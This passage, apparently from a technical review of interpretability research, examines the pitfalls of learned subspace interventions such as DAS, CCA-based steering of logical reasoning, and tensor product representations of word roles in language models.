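The directions in GPT-2 came from a linear search. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the map between hidden states and variables can take any invertible form. Their theorem, that any network then matches any algorithm, rests on five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
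3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the map powerful. If every hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the input, run the algorithm itself, and select a state that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

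Their experiments show that learning such a map is often possible. They replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible non-linear network and applied it to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a variable for name order in the indirect-object task. IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout the model's training, even though the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes a network that can do the task. IIA was low in another experiment, where the training and test sets shared no names.

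The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps of the kind DAS uses, because a rotation preserves all distances and angles. It can only exchange information that already lies along fixed directions, and can't look up an input and rearrange the states to suit it. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability and approached 100% only at the end of training.

This protection works only if the network represents the variable linearly. If it does not, a linear search misses the variable, but a more flexible search may find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. It may be less serious in practice than in theory. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with non-linear representations, but reports no known example of a non-linear causal variable in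 a large pretrained language model.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that requiring a linear map is not a complete safeguard either, because some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of a variable. In one task, such a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations in the more demanding tasks, but adding another linear map made spurious links more likely.

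### States the network does not form by itself

The toy network's natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces the state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent and shows that ordinary swaps often create them.

Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The researchers prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also tested patching with mean differences, reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, and Boundless DAS. With each method,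 the edited states differed more from natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

Some divergence is harmless. If Wv = 0 for the next weight matrix W, adding v to the hidden state h doesn't change the result of that step, because W(h + v) = Wh. Later layers may also depend only on the sign of a coordinate, in which case an unusually large value does no damage.

Editing a hidden state can be harmful in two ways. The edited state may activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive and still produce the answer the researcher predicted, which makes a wrong hypothesis look right. It may also change the model's behaviour in situations that the experiment does not test. Grant and colleagues constructed small synthetic examples of both, and they stress that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. Activating an unused pathway may be acceptable if the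 edit is meant to control a model, but it undermines an explanation of how the model works.

As a remedy, the paper adds a penalty when training the subspace, called the counterfactual latent loss, which keeps edited states closer to natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence between edited and natural states without lowering accuracy. A second version penalises divergence only along the directions that carry the variables, and it improved interventions on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. The paper presents the penalty as a first step and does not show that it removes every pernicious case of divergence.

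### A part with three times the effect of the whole

In the GPT-2 table, the learned residual direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen and shows that it is common.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state. Let w be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's preference for the source's answer changes as the state moves in each direction. To first order, meaning for changes small enough to treat the rest of the network as linear, replacing the whole state has the effect

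w·Δ

A swap along a unit direction d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

(w·d)(d·Δ)

These effects sum to w·Δ over a complete set of perpendicular directions. If replacing the whole state has effect T and replacing it along one direction has effect 3T, the effects along the remaining directions must sum to −2T.

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction d = (0.924, 0.383) lies halfway between Δ and w. A swap along d moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of about 1.21, and the perpendicular direction contributes the remaining −0.21. The swap changes the second coordinate by 0.354 even though the two inputs have the same value there, and the rest of the full patch undoes that change. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but a swap along the new halfway direction, which again combines a disconnected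 direction with a dormant one, has an effect of 0.5.

The network determines how large a part's effect can get, and the training objective determines how close the search comes to that limit. When all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, the limit is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change of state. The median angle in tasks with two possible answers was 79.7°, which gives about 3.3.

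DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling until the model gives the target answer a probability of 1. The source run itself gives that answer a lower probability, so the loss favours directions with inflated effects.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final hidden state at the last position, where patching the whole state reproduces the source run's output exactly. The effect of DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the whole-state patching effect, T, in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. When they kept the same initial directions and changed only the objective, to a squared error aimed at T, the learned effects were a median of 3% from T.

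They also tried CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. CDAS keeps the same swap but trains it to match the source run's whole next-token distribution instead of maximizing the probability of one answer. Its median effect was between 0.91T and 1.06T.

In earlier layers, the state at one position usually produces only part of T, so T is still too strong a target. Training with squared error toward T produced larger effects than patching the whole state at the same place, and CDAS also produced effects at many places where whole-state patching had none. Learned effects stayed close to the whole-state effect only when the researchers measured that effect at each place and used it as the target.

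Across six models with up to a billion parameters, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In a film review containing the phrase "I cherished it", patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.09T, while patching only the learned direction had an effect of 0.86T. Most of the difference arose because the edit made the last position attend more to that word. Fixing all later attention weights at their original values reduced the learned direction's effect to 0.09T. Over all the places, fixing attention removed 58% of the excess over whole-state patching but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

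At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. The DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04T. Two features inside the state may be cancelling each other at these places, but the later layers receive only their sum, so the network passes on almost nothing of what DAS separates.

### What this changes in benchmarks

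CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, ranks methods by how far their swaps shift the log odds. DAS scored highest, typically two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had exchanged the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the tasks. With the error fixed, simple mean differences and probes scored nearly as high as whole-state patching on those tasks, but DAS still scored higher on all 19.

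They conclude that DAS's lead is excess effect and does not show that DAS finds a better location for the variable. CausalGym's own selectivity measure, which subtracts a method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels, supports this. By this measure, DAS typically did no better than whole-state patching at seven of nine model sizes. But the re-analysis still supported the path that CausalGym had inferred for words such as "ever", which need a "no" earlier in the sentence.

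Two other benchmarks, RAVEL and MIB, mainly measure how often a swap produces the right answer. These accuracy scores can't reveal an inflated effect once whole-state patching gets every answer right. RAVEL also tests whether swapping one attribute leaves the others unchanged, which effect sizes don't measure. Whole-state patching is bound to fail this test because it copies all the attributes at once, so it is a good reference for the size of an effect but not for how cleanly a method separates attributes.

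For reports of learned effects, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps:

1. Patch the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the whole state has no effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

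They also recommend repeating the swap with attention fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched forward passes per pair of inputs.

A wrong direction can have a ratio of 1. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass the test. Conversely, the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a ratio of 1.14, even though good independent evidence supports it. The reference can also be too low if the network uses three or more parts of a sentence together.

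### One study with several controls

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave language models short texts about an object with two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting. In linguistics, a "mental space" is a context, such as a painting, a belief, a dream or the past, in which an object can have different properties. The researchers looked for a subspace that selects which context the model reads the colour from, and DAS could control this choice with four dimensions or fewer.

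The researchers made swaps in random subspaces to measure how much an arbitrary edit would achieve. They also measured how often a simple splice of hidden states transferred the other colour, as a leakage baseline. They credited the learned subspace only with its margin above these baselines. To test transfer, they trained a subspace on one kind of context and applied it to the others. It performed well above the random level in Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, with a transfer index between 0.71 and 0.89. In a related steering experiment, they used 20 random directions for comparison because single random draws had proved unreliable.

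Transfer is the most informative of these results. A direction fitted to sentences about paintings would not obviously work on sentences about beliefs or yesterday unless the model treated these contexts similarly. But all the contexts share a sentence pattern and a small set of colours, so transfer could partly reflect a common route to the output. The objective also maximised the probability of the other context's colour, and objectives of this kind inflate effects. The transfer results are therefore better evidence that the contexts share a subspace than that the model relies on it as much as the swaps suggest.

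Steele and colleagues also tried to control the colour in reality and the colour in the painting independently, using separate subspaces, but they report only partial success.

### Checks for a claim of isolation

A researcher who claims to have isolated a variable should be able to report the following:

- **New material.** The swap works with names, values and sentence patterns that were absent from training. This exposes maps that memorise, though an inflated effect can survive it.
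- **Baselines.** The score clearly exceeds those of an inert subspace, many random subspaces of the same size, and the same search on a network with random weights.
- **Whole-state effect.** Whole-state patching at the same place also changes the output, and the report gives the ratio of the two effects.
- **Connected part.** Most of the effect remains after removing the dimensions that later weights ignore, with the remaining direction rescaled to length one.
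- **Natural states.** The edited states lie within the range that ordinary inputs produce. If they don't, the researcher shows that the difference has no bearing on the claim.
- **Side effects.** Other variables keep their values, including some that the training objective did not protect. Whole-state patching can't pass this check, so a learned subspace that does has shown something extra.
- **Transfer.** The same subspace, without retraining, controls the variable in other tasks that should depend on it.
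- **Writers and readers.** Earlier components write the variable into the subspace during normal runs, and later components respond to it there. In GPT-2, the heads that write and use name order supplied this evidence for the residual-stream direction, and the MLP direction had none.

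## A subspace shared by natural-language and symbolic proofs

DAS needs a hypothesised algorithm, and its training selects directions by their effect on the output. Other methods use only the hidden states. If a model processes the same content in two forms, the directions along which both sets of states vary together may represent the content rather than the form. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026) applied this idea to logical proofs written in both English and symbols. Amplifying the shared part of the hidden states made several small open models more accurate on logic problems, but it is harder to establish that the shared part represents logic.

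### Finding what two versions of a proof share

An English proof might run "Alice is young. All young people are students. Therefore Alice is a student." Its symbolic version is young(alice), ∀x (young(x) → student(x)), student(alice). Fang and colleagues turned such pairs into a subspace in four steps, separately for each layer:

1. They ran the model on both versions and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the proof. Each proof then had one English vector and one symbolic vector.
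2. They compressed both sets with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the vectors vary along them. They kept enough directions to cover 98% of the variance.
3. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) found 32 directions in the English vectors, each with a partner in the symbolic vectors, such that the coordinates along the two partners were as strongly correlated as possible.
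4. They mapped the 32 English directions back into the full space of hidden states and converted them into perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of U in the projection P = UUᵀ.

To see what CCA does, suppose that each vector has only two entries and that there are four proofs.

| Proof | English (x₁, x₂) | Symbolic (y₁, y₂) | x₁ − 2x₂ | y₂ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
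| B | (1, 1) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 |
| C | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| D | (−3, −1) | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

No English entry correlates strongly with a symbolic entry. The correlation between x₁ and y₂ is 0.32, and the other three are zero. But the combinations in the last two columns agree perfectly, and CCA finds the weights that produce them. It then looks for further pairs of combinations that are uncorrelated with those already found.

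CCA will find perfect correlations even in random numbers if each hidden state has more entries than there are proofs. The states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, and Fang and colleagues had between 951 and 1,500 proofs per benchmark, so the compression in step 2 is essential.

CCA works with deviations from the average, so it can't detect anything that stays the same across all the proofs, such as a rule applied the same way in every one. Names, properties and answers differ from problem to problem and appear in both the natural-language and symbolic versions, so CCA can pick them up even if they have nothing to do with logic.

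The two versions also share more text than the description suggests. For PrOntoQA, a benchmark of generated puzzles about made-up categories such as "wumpuses", the symbolic version keeps the premises and the question in English. FOLIO, which pairs short English stories with logical formulas, has no model proofs, so the researchers used the premises, the hypothesis and a sentence, worded identically in both versions, that states the correct label.

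### An amplifier for what is already there

While the model writes its chain of thought, the method changes the hidden state of each new token at one layer:

h′ = h + λ‖h‖ · Ph/‖Ph‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. The edit adds a vector to h in the same direction as the part of h inside the subspace. The added vector's length is a fraction λ of the length of h. The edit does not change the states of the question itself.

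Let E = ‖Ph‖²/‖h‖², which Fang and colleagues call the projection energy. It is the share of the state's squared length that lies in the subspace. The formula then becomes

h′ = (I − P)h + (1 + λ/√E)Ph

so the edit multiplies the part inside the subspace by a number and changes nothing else. Take the earlier state (2, 1, 5) and the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coordinate along the direction is 2, and E is 4/30, or 0.13. With λ = 0.08 the multiplier is 1.22, and the coordinate rises to 2.44. Had it been −2, it would have become −2.44.

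This edit amplifies the part of each hidden state that already lies in the shared subspace, whereas a steering vector for a single reasoning behaviour pushes every state the same way. The edit adds no premise, rule or symbolic formula, and if the part in the subspace favours a wrong conclusion, the edit strengthens that too. The method uses the symbolic proofs only to help choose the subspace's directions.

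Amplification can still help because later layers normalise the state before using it, so enlarging one part reduces the relative weight of the rest. If a model has the right information but too much else in the state interferes with it, amplifying that information might be enough.

### Accuracy against cheaper and costlier methods

Fang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-mini on FOLIO, PrOntoQA and two versions of ProofWriter, a set of questions about small collections of facts and rules. In the closed-world version, anything that doesn't follow from the facts counts as false, and in the open-world version it may be unknown. They fitted a new subspace for each model and benchmark. They tried eight layers and seven values of λ on separate development questions and used the best combination on the test questions.

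The main baseline is greedy chain of thought, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Steering beat it in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 11.0 points, with a median of 3.6. The researchers give no error margins, and some gains amount to only a few more questions answered correctly. But chance would rarely produce 20 gains out of 20, even allowing for the overlap between the tests.

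Two other baselines did not edit hidden states. One put three worked examples in the prompt. The other was self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced: the model samples several chains of thought, here three, and returns the most common answer. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Greedy | Three examples | Vote of three | Steering |
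|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 51.7 | 60.6 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| PrOntoQA | 70.6 | 72.4 | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| ProofWriter, closed world | 51.4 | 66.4 | 47.2 | 55.6 |
| ProofWriter, open world | 50.7 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 55.3 |

The FOLIO result is the best known, but it comes from a test set of only 203 questions, on which steering added 19 correct answers. The development set used to choose among 56 settings had 50 questions.

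Across all five models, three worked examples gave the best accuracy in 11 of the 20 combinations, steering in six and voting in two, with one tie. Examples make the prompt longer, whereas steering barely slows the model (176 tokens per second instead of 179). But steering takes more preparation, since it needs about a thousand solved problems in two versions to find the subspace, plus questions for tuning, while the prompt needs only three solved problems.

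Steering beat voting in 14 combinations with about a third of the compute. But three votes are a modest baseline, especially on true-or-false questions, where all wrong answers are the same and can't split the vote. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore raises 70% accuracy to 78%, but lowers 40% to 35%. Voting also helps less on newer models. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that its gains level off after few samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

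Steering can be combined with other methods. On PrOntoQA, adding it to Llama-3.1-8B with no new tuning raised accuracy from 72.4% to 74.6% with three examples and from 79.0% to 81.0% with voting. Steering also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model specialised for reasoning, from 87.2% to 93.2% at the best of six steering strengths and to 89.8% at the worst.

### What the subspace contains

Amplifying the state along random directions gave Llama-3.1-8B no systematic gain on PrOntoQA and often lowered its accuracy. A negative λ, which shrinks or reverses the state's component in the learned subspace, lowered accuracy sharply. The gain therefore depends on which subspace is amplified, and it also varies with the subspace's size. With the same layer and strength, accuracy was 73.0% with 16 directions, 75.4% with 32 and 71.0% with 64, the last barely above the unsteered 70.6%.

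Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because they capture little of what distinguishes one proof from another. A stricter test would use the 32 leading principal components of the English proofs alone, or run CCA on English proofs paired with the wrong symbolic ones. If those subspaces worked as well, pairing each English proof with its symbolic version would have contributed nothing.

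The best evidence that the subspace captures something general comes from other datasets. Fang and colleagues took a subspace fitted to PrOntoQA and applied it to LogiQA 2.0, a set of questions from Chinese civil service exams.

| Test | Model | Greedy | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, does the conclusion follow? | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| LogiQA, does the conclusion follow? | Phi-3-mini | 52.6 | 56.2 |
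| LogiQA, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| LogiQA, multiple choice | Phi-3-mini | 51.8 | 54.4 |

Accuracy on ReClor, another reading test, rose from 53.4 to 56.6% for Llama. This gain on exam passages suggests that the subspace holds more than information about wumpuses. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accuracy stayed almost the same (65.2 and 65.0%), which the researchers take as a sign that steering leaves other abilities intact. But they retuned λ for LogiQA and not for HellaSwag, so the difference in results does not show that the benefit is specific to logic.

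Their own analysis suggests that the subspace captures a mixture of subject matter and logic. In PrOntoQA proofs, the tokens with the highest projection energy were names and categories. Negations and quantifiers such as "every" had less, but clearly some. One would expect this if CCA mostly picked up what each problem is about.

Projection energy also weakly predicts whether a chain of thought ends in the right answer. At the best layer, a randomly chosen correct chain had a higher average energy than a randomly chosen incorrect one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Vocabulary could explain this. One failed chain kept repeating "we cannot conclude anything", which contains no names or categories, and a chain full of such phrases would have low energy whatever the model was computing.

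Some of the improvement may have a similarly mundane cause. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it did not arrive within 1,024 tokens. Under steering, chains that had been wrong became almost ten lines shorter on average, while those that had been right became two lines longer. Steering evidently helped the model stop looping, which is useful but can happen without the model applying any rule of logic better than before.

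Directions for logic may also encode other content. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) found that models represent the validity of an argument and the plausibility of its content along strongly aligned directions, and that steering along either one biases judgements of the other. Plausibility could matter in FOLIO's stories, though it matters little in puzzles about wumpuses.

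### Separate operations behind the same label

A conclusion can fail for many reasons, which a single subspace for logic does not distinguish. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, asked whether models distinguish these reasons. The models had to judge whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "The company hired three new engineers last month" entails "The company hired new engineers." Replacing "hired" in the hypothesis with "did not hire" or "fired" creates a contradiction, through negation in the first case and an antonym in the second.

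For each of six such operations, they took 300 pairs of hypotheses and subtracted the hidden state for the original hypothesis in each pair from the state for the altered one. The four main directions of variation in these differences formed the operation's subspace. They ran this on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

A linear classifier identified the operation from the projected differences with 85 to 99% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. But three of the operations always produced contradictions and the other three always produced the "neutral" label, so much of this accuracy could come from detecting the label. Directions for the label accounted for 88% of the variation. When the classifier had to distinguish operations with the same label, accuracy fell to 54% for contradictions and 66% for neutral cases, compared with 33% for guessing. The models do represent something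 about the operation, but much less cleanly than the 85 to 99% accuracy suggests.

One of the operations, "abstraction", looks mislabelled. It replaces a specific term with a general one. In the study's example, "engineers" becomes "staff" and the result is labelled neutral, but a company that hired engineers also hired staff, so the label should probably be entailment. Abstraction also had the most distinctive subspace on average, and that finding needs rechecking with corrected labels.

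Aljaafari and colleagues then added operation vectors to the hidden states of unaltered examples. In three models this often changed the answer to the expected label. For example, adding the average difference for negation did so in 96% of cases in Phi-3 but only 6% in Qwen2.5-3B. Because the test measures only the label, it doesn't show whether the model now treats the sentence as negated or is just more likely to answer "contradiction". Vectors for one operation sometimes also changed answers for another, and the operations with the most distinctive subspaces did not reliably interfere the least.

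The fourth model, Gemma3-4B, had the most distinctive subspaces but hardly responded to steering. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that a clear geometric structure does not necessarily make steering possible. Another possible explanation is that the steering was too weak for Gemma. They used the same three strengths in every model, although by their own measure the operations moved Gemma's residual stream at least eleven times as much as any other model's, so a push that is large for Phi-3 may be negligible for Gemma. Fang and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by scaling the edit to the length of the state.

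### Restoring, removing and transferring a subspace

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, ran more demanding tests of a shared subspace. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the model sees some examples, then reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word. They used a generalised form of CCA, comparing layers instead of languages, to find directions that the middle and late layers share. They kept only the directions along which the layers agreed more strongly than they did when the pairing of states with words was shuffled. In Llama-3.1 70B, this left about 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions.

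They compared the subspace with random ones of the same size in four experiments:

- **Restoring.** They corrupted the prompt and copied only the subspace part of the state from the intact run. At the best layers this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word after they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 88% after they corrupted the words, and 98% after they corrupted the question.
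- **Removing.** Deleting the subspace part cut the probability of the correct word to roughly a third at the most sensitive layers. The model still had other routes to the answer.
- **Isolating.** Keeping only the subspace part preserved nearly all of the performance, except in the last layers.
- **Transferring.** They took the difference between two words' states under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace under another set, and added it there. The model's preference shifted strongly towards the other word, almost as much as with a difference from the same set of examples.

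In the 70B model, the learned subspace clearly outperformed random subspaces in all four, and the attention heads that mattered for the task wrote into it. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the subspace than a rise in accuracy is, but they don't isolate a rule of inference. By the middle layers, the intact state may already contain the answer, such as "moon", and copying it into a damaged run would then restore that answer regardless of how the model computed it.

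The tests also worked less well in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often did as well as the learned one or better. The learned subspace had about 1,537 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of that size keeps three quarters of the space, so it is bound to contain most of what the model needs.

With 32 directions, the logical subspace is small enough for such comparisons to be informative. Using negative values of λ is already close to a removal test, but it cannot show whether the model has lost the logic or lost track of who the proof is about. A swap test could distinguish the two. It would take two problems with the same names and categories but different rules, exchange only the subspace part of their states, and check whether each conclusion now follows the other problem's rules.

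## Editing representations that pair words with roles

"All gamblers are painters" and "All painters are gamblers" contain the same words but support different conclusions, so a model that reasons with such sentences has to represent which word is in which position. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network of neurons can do this.

Adding word vectors together doesn't preserve which word has which role. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 3), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (3, 4), leaving out the verb. Using a separate vector for each combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", would distinguish the two sentences. But the model would then need a vector for every word in every role, and having one of these vectors wouldn't help it form the others.

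### Fillers, roles and their products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed representing a structure by pairing its elements, called fillers, with their positions, called roles. In a sentence, a filler could be a word and its role could be the subject. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, which can be reused in different pairs. Multiplying each entry of f by each entry of r gives a matrix, the outer product f ⊗ r, which represents the pair. The sum of these matrices represents the whole structure and is called a tensor product representation.

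Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, "cats chase dogs" becomes

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [2 0; 1 0] + [1 1; 3 3] = [3 1; 4 3]

"Dogs chase cats" becomes [3 2; 4 1]. The first column is (3, 4) in both cases, as in the plain sum, but the second column differs.

Unbinding recovers the filler of a role by multiplying the matrix by a vector u whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's. For the subject, u is (1, −1), and [3 1; 4 3]u = (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Multiplying by the role vector itself is simpler but works only if the role vectors are perpendicular. Here it gives (3, 4), a mixture of both animals.

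A single matrix can also rearrange the whole structure. Multiplying [3 1; 4 3] on the right by [1 1; 0 −1] gives [3 2; 4 1], which swaps the subject and object without reading out either word. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes such operations on entire structures as one purpose of the design.

Hidden states are vectors, and their entries have no reason to line up with the entries of such a matrix. The version used to analyse networks therefore adds a linear map W and a fixed vector b:

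h = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

W turns the matrix into a vector with the right number of dimensions and may rotate and stretch it. The individual numbers then look meaningless, but each role still has its own subspace, made up of the vectors W(f ⊗ r) for all fillers f. The same filler vectors are used for every role.

### Replacing a network's states with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks end up with states of this form although nobody designed them that way. Their method, DISCOVER, extends work on recurrent networks in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018). It has four steps:

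1. Run the network on many inputs and record its hidden states.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the roles, and list the filler-role pairs in each input.
3. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output is as close as possible to the recorded states, measured by squared error. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. On new inputs, put the equation's output in place of the real states and let the network finish. The approximation accuracy is the share of inputs for which the entire output is correct.

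DISCOVER fits only the hidden states and uses the output afterwards as a test, so it does not use the objective that inflates DAS's effects.

The first experiments used small networks that read a list of up to six letters and then copied it, reversed it or interleaved it, taking letters alternately from the start and the end. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in "Q M Z C" | Number of roles |
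|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second and third from the end | 21 |
| Wickelroles | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

They trained ten copies of each of four network designs on each task. The bidirectional scheme averaged at least 97.3% accuracy in all 12 combinations of design and task, and more than 99% in 11 of them. Bag of words, which ignores order, did poorly throughout. Wickelroles always did worse than bidirectional roles even though they gave the equation far more adjustable parameters, so flexibility alone does not explain the bidirectional scheme's success. Of the one-way schemes, left-to-right roles mostly fit better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing.

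Standard transformers were the easiest case, because each of their vectors needs to hold only one letter. The researchers therefore also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose output stage receives only one vector. This vector has to encode the whole list, and the equation still fitted it.

As a check, they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where input order doesn't matter. The bag-of-words scheme now fitted reasonably well. The best scheme for each design averaged between 87% and 98%, which suggests that these networks followed the equation less closely or used roles nobody had tried.

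### Full stops in seven language models

In a language model, it is less obvious which hidden state encodes a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues began with the one at the full stop, the first position where a left-to-right model has processed the entire sentence. They studied seven open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

For each model, a separate transformer was trained to reconstruct the preceding text from the state at the full stop. Counting only word-for-word matches, it reproduced every simple subject-verb-object sentence, and typically more than 85% of word lists and more than half of a set of complex sentences. It did about as well when given the equation's output instead of the real states, using bidirectional roles for lists and grammatical roles for simple sentences.

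On complex sentences, the reader was more accurate with the equation than with the real states it was trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96% with the equation and 71% with the real states. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model represents the structure imperfectly and that the equation provides a clean version. The equation may also supply details that the real state has lost, because it starts from the correct words in the correct roles. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the reader relies on than of how much of a sentence the state preserves.

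Linear position fitted these states better than grammatical position, even when the researchers trained the reader to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar in GPT-OSS

A newly trained reader might use structure that the language model itself does not use. For a stronger test, McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's own states and had GPT-OSS generate the answer. They replaced the state of every token in the problem at all 25 layers and kept only the states of the fixed instructions and worked examples.

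The model did six tasks. It evaluated expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms, and predicted the output of short Python programs. It also turned active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present tense, and statements into questions. Before editing, its accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on turning active sentences into passive ones, and above 96% on the other four tasks.

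In the best role scheme, each state holds the current token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the state at "helped" contains "The", "spy" and "helped". The role of "spy" in that state combines its own position (subject noun) with that of "helped" (verb). A hand-written parser for each task supplied the positions. With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on every task. Schemes in which each state holds only its own token did worse.

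Roles based on linear position worked almost as well on the three grammar tasks, so replacing whole states does not show which kind of position the model uses there. Editing single roles gives better evidence about this.

### Changing a word and moving a word

Because the equation is a sum, one can remove a single pair and add another. To put a new filler in a role,

h′ = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

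In the cats-and-dogs example, replacing the subject "cats" with "dogs" adds [−1 0; 2 0] to the matrix and gives [2 1; 6 3]. Unbinding the object still gives (1, 3). The fixed vector b cancels out, and the edit preserves anything in the state that the equation does not model.

To move a word, the researcher keeps the filler and changes the role. Take "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". The edit subtracts "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adds it as an adjective of the object:

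h′ = h − W(f_clever ⊗ r_subject adjective) + W(f_clever ⊗ r_object adjective)

The network should then behave as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) had already made such edits in a recurrent network.

In the small letter networks, replacing letters in this way worked almost every time. Replacing words in the full-stop states also worked nearly as often as the reader succeeded on unedited ones. GPT-OSS required many simultaneous edits, because the scheme places each word in the states of all later tokens. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues edited every state from "spy" to the full stop, at every layer. They ran 100 trials of each kind of edit, including these:

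| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
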